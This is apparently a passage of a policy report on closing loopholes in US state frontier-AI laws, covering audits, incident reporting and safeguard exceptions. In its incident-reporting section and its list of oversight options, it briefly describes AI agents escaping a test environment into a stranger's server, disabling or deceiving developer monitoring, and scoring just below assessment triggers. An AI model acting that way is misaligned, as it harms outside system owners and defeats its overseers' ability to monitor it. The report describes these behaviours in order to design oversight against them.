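The state AI laws count affiliates' revenue and later fine-tuning, which stops the simplest kinds of splitting, but they don't stop a company from dividing one large update into several "minor" ones. A safety framework could prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version. Suppose full tests are due after a ten-point rise on a hacking benchmark, and each update adds four points. The company would have to test the third update, whereas it would never have to test if it compared each update only with the previous one. This method will sometimes trigger unnecessary tests because scores vary by chance.

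Relabelling is harder to prevent. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties for in-house models on what a system does rather than what its developer calls it. The duties could apply if the system does work the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble verifying any of this, so Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total computation a model uses while running. Computation is easier to check but may not track risk. A law could use both, requiring notice above a certain amount of computation and heavier duties for systems that do sensitive work.

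### Notice, remaining duties and public records

Requiring notice prevents people from using an exception in secret, though it does little good if nobody at the agency reads the notices. Giving notice can take very little effort, as it did for publishers of encryption code, who only had to send one email. But notice has to be compulsory. Under the FDA's voluntary system, food companies can withdraw a notice when they expect the agency to find their evidence insufficient.

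Keeping some duties in force stops an exception from removing more than its purpose requires. A research team may need relief from product documentation, but it doesn't need permission to leave a dangerous model's weights unprotected. Laboratories that used their own COVID tests before the FDA had authorized them still had to apply for authorization, which helped the agency find faulty tests. Each duty that remains makes the exception less useful to honest users, so legislators should keep only those that protect other people or leave evidence.

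A public record lets outsiders see an exception growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* required the technical panel to report every year, for each use, how much methyl bromide each country requested, was allowed, and licensed or used. The exemption worked worst with the American stockpile, which the record did not show in full until 2006. Publishing details can expose trade secrets or security flaws, but totals are usually safe. California could publish how often developers relied on SB 53's exclusion for evaluation without naming any models.

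### Caps and expiry dates

A cap limits the combined effect of many uses that each seem reasonable. The methyl bromide caps were in tonnes, and the American cap on sulphur dioxide was also set by weight. AI has no equally obvious unit, but some exceptions involve things that a regulator can count. A law could let a developer share an unreleased model with up to 50 organisations for 60 days of testing before the developer has to publish a transparency report. A company that described 300 paying customers as testers would then have to publish one. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, and a good test might need 51 organisations.

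An expiry date keeps an exception from outlasting its reason, provided that whoever wants a renewal must bring fresh evidence to a decision-maker who might refuse. European governments could renew their own pesticide authorisations each season, whereas a country that wanted more methyl bromide had to persuade the treaty's other members. Frequent renewals take time and make investment riskier, so the period should depend on how fast the facts change. Three months may be right for a comparison between AI models, but it would be far too short for a university's research exemption.

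### Outside decision-makers

When the people who benefit from an exception also decide whether it applies, they can resolve every doubtful case in their own favour. Separating these roles within a company is one partial remedy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies set up a team to supervise internal deployment and a board to oversee decisions about it. This would be quick and would keep secrets inside the company, but the company would still choose the members of both bodies and could overrule them.

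Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find problems.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that auditors must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but developers can restrict note-taking and require them to work on the premises. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer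 must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although frontier AI has few settled standards of its own.

Illinois's audits should catch companies that break their promises, but they may miss the use of exceptions. Using an exception does not deviate from the law, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance without mentioning that the developer had relied on five exceptions. Illinois could fix this by requiring auditors to list every exception the developer used and say whether the evidence supported its use.

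The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on other financial ties helps, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license the organisations that audit developers, as Dunne describes. A licence that the government can withdraw would give auditors a reason to be strict. But the draft would override other state AI laws, so its audits could replace those in Illinois rather than add to them.

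The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) supports California's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. It recommends that the state build up the organisations that can assess AI companies, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These priorities are sensible, and the first two would also help the state police exceptions, because California currently relies on companies' claims much more than it checks them.

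Some companies have voluntarily given independent evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four outside assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

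Some limits on what an evaluator can publish are reasonable, since a report might describe an unfixed security flaw. But a right to redact is also an exception to openness, and the same tools can keep it narrow. The evaluator could disclose how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions. Each publication delay could end on a fixed date unless the company shows that the flaw still needs fixing. Agreed limits on what the evaluator may examine are harder to deal with, because it can't report on an exception it never had permission to examine.

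### Checking internal use

Kwon and Casper set out several other options for models that stay inside a company, without endorsing any one of them:

- Companies could keep continuous records of changes, tests and incidents for regulators to inspect. This suits models that change daily, but it is expensive and requires inspectors who understand the records.
- New assessments could be due when a model gains a dangerous capability, starts a sensitive kind of work or shows a pattern of worrying behaviour. Companies might train models to score just below the trigger.
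- Confidential reports could include test data and methods as well as conclusions. The government would need secure systems and skilled staff to handle them.
- Penalties could rise with revenue, or a company could lose the right to release models until its internal use complies. Executives who knowingly misrepresent a system could be personally liable.

Confidential reports with the underlying data look like the best first step. California already collects summaries and New York's law will require them from January 2027, so both states would mainly have to ask for more. Penalties matter less until regulators can detect violations. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of information.

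### An incident-reporting rule that covers testing

SB 53's rule left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. A replacement could read:

> 1. A developer must notify the state within 72 hours of learning that its frontier model, during training, testing or use, entered a computer system without the owner's permission, disabled or deceived the developer's monitoring, or killed or injured anyone.
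> 2. The developer need not report behaviour that it set out to test, if the behaviour affected only systems that it controls or whose owners agreed in writing to the test, and injured nobody.
> 3. To rely on paragraph 2, the developer must write a test plan beforehand, keep the plan and logs for five years, and prove on request that it met the conditions.
> 4. Every three months, the developer must tell the state how many tests it ran under paragraph 2. The state must publish the yearly total.
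> 5. Events with a common cause need only one report. If a developer fails to keep or review its logs, the law treats it as knowing what they would have shown.

An honest company runs 400 hacking tests in three months. Its models break into simulated servers thousands of times, and the company reports only the number of tests. Then an agent finds a misconfigured connection and logs in to a stranger's server. Engineers notice on Wednesday morning, and the company sends a short notice by Saturday morning, even though it doesn't yet know how the agent got out.

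An evasive company has the same accident. Its test plan defined the test environment as "any system the model can reach", so it claims that the stranger's server was part of the test. That claim fails because the server's owner never agreed. The company then stops reviewing its logs to avoid learning anything it would have to report, but paragraph 5 treats it as knowing what the logs contain. The company might still escape detection if the owner notices nothing and no employee speaks up, so the rule works better alongside audits.

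Unlike OpenAI's proposed amendment, this version would always cover agents that disable monitoring inside their developer's own network. Its main drawback is that the state would receive reports of many minor incidents and would need staff to find the serious ones.

### A competitor clause with an end date

A company that wants to keep a clause about competitors could replace it with this:

> The company may relax a safeguard against misuse because of a competitor's model only if the public can already use that model, and only in the area of risk that the company compared. An outside evaluator with no stake in the result must first test both models and confirm that the competitor's model is at least as capable and less well protected, and that attackers could easily switch to it. The company must publish its reasons and the evaluator's findings 30 days before the change. The change ends after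 90 days unless the evaluator repeats the tests and confirms the findings, and it ends within 14 days if the competitor fixes the problem. The company may not compare itself with a competitor that relaxed its own safeguards under a similar clause. Monitoring, incident reporting and security for model weights must continue. The company may not make the same change by another route, including an amendment to this policy.

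Suppose an honest company's chemistry filter blocks many harmless questions from students. The evaluator confirms that a new open-weight model answers the same questions and is just as capable as the company's. The company publishes the findings, waits 30 days and loosens the filter. Later renewals are quick because nobody can recall the open model. The outside check has delayed the students' access to answers by a month or two.

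An evasive company wants to cut monitoring costs before a launch. It cites a rumour that a rival's unreleased model has no monitoring. This fails because the public can't use that model and paragraph 6 protects monitoring. The company then cites a popular open model to justify dropping its filters against hacking. This also fails, because the evaluator finds that the company's own model is much better at hacking. Finally, the company deletes paragraph 7 and amends the policy. No clause in a voluntary policy can prevent this, because whoever can amend the policy can amend the clause. A law could prevent it by requiring outside approval for any amendment that weakens a safeguard.

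Paragraph 5 is meant to prevent a chain of comparisons like the one that brought a faulty artificial hip to American patients, but it would sometimes be unfair to a company whose competitor had relaxed its safeguards for good reasons.

### Objections

Plans, logs and notices take researchers' time away from experiments, and a small laboratory may drop a useful project rather than risk a compliance mistake. These burdens are a good reason to exempt work with weak models entirely and to require very little when a test stays inside the laboratory, but not to exempt a large developer's test that reaches someone else's computers.

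**Secrets.** A regulator's files on frontier models would attract spies and competitors, and a leak could do more damage than the exception itself. On-site review, as Illinois allows, leaves most of the material with the company. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle sensitive information. Companies can also claim secrecy too often, as the dispute over the methyl bromide stockpile showed, so someone other than the company should decide whether a claim is justified.

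A 30-day notice period would be dangerous if a company had to deploy an unapproved model to stop an ongoing attack. An emergency route should let the company act first and seek approval within a day, as European police can with live facial recognition. The company should have to stop if the authority refuses. A change in a competitor's safeguards would rarely be urgent enough to justify using this route.

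**Expertise.** Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Experts also move between the field's institutions. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs, which could help pay for staff. States could also share a panel of experts, much as the methyl bromide committee used specialists from many countries and had them declare their interests.

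Stricter checks give companies another reason to promise less. An Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California must make early. The state could require any safeguard that several leading companies already use, which would stop a company from dropping it to make an audit easier. Companies might then hesitate to be among the first to adopt a new safeguard, for fear of making it compulsory. A trial period of a year or two, in which a company could test a new safeguard without having to keep it, would reduce that fear, but the trial would be another exception and would need its own end date.
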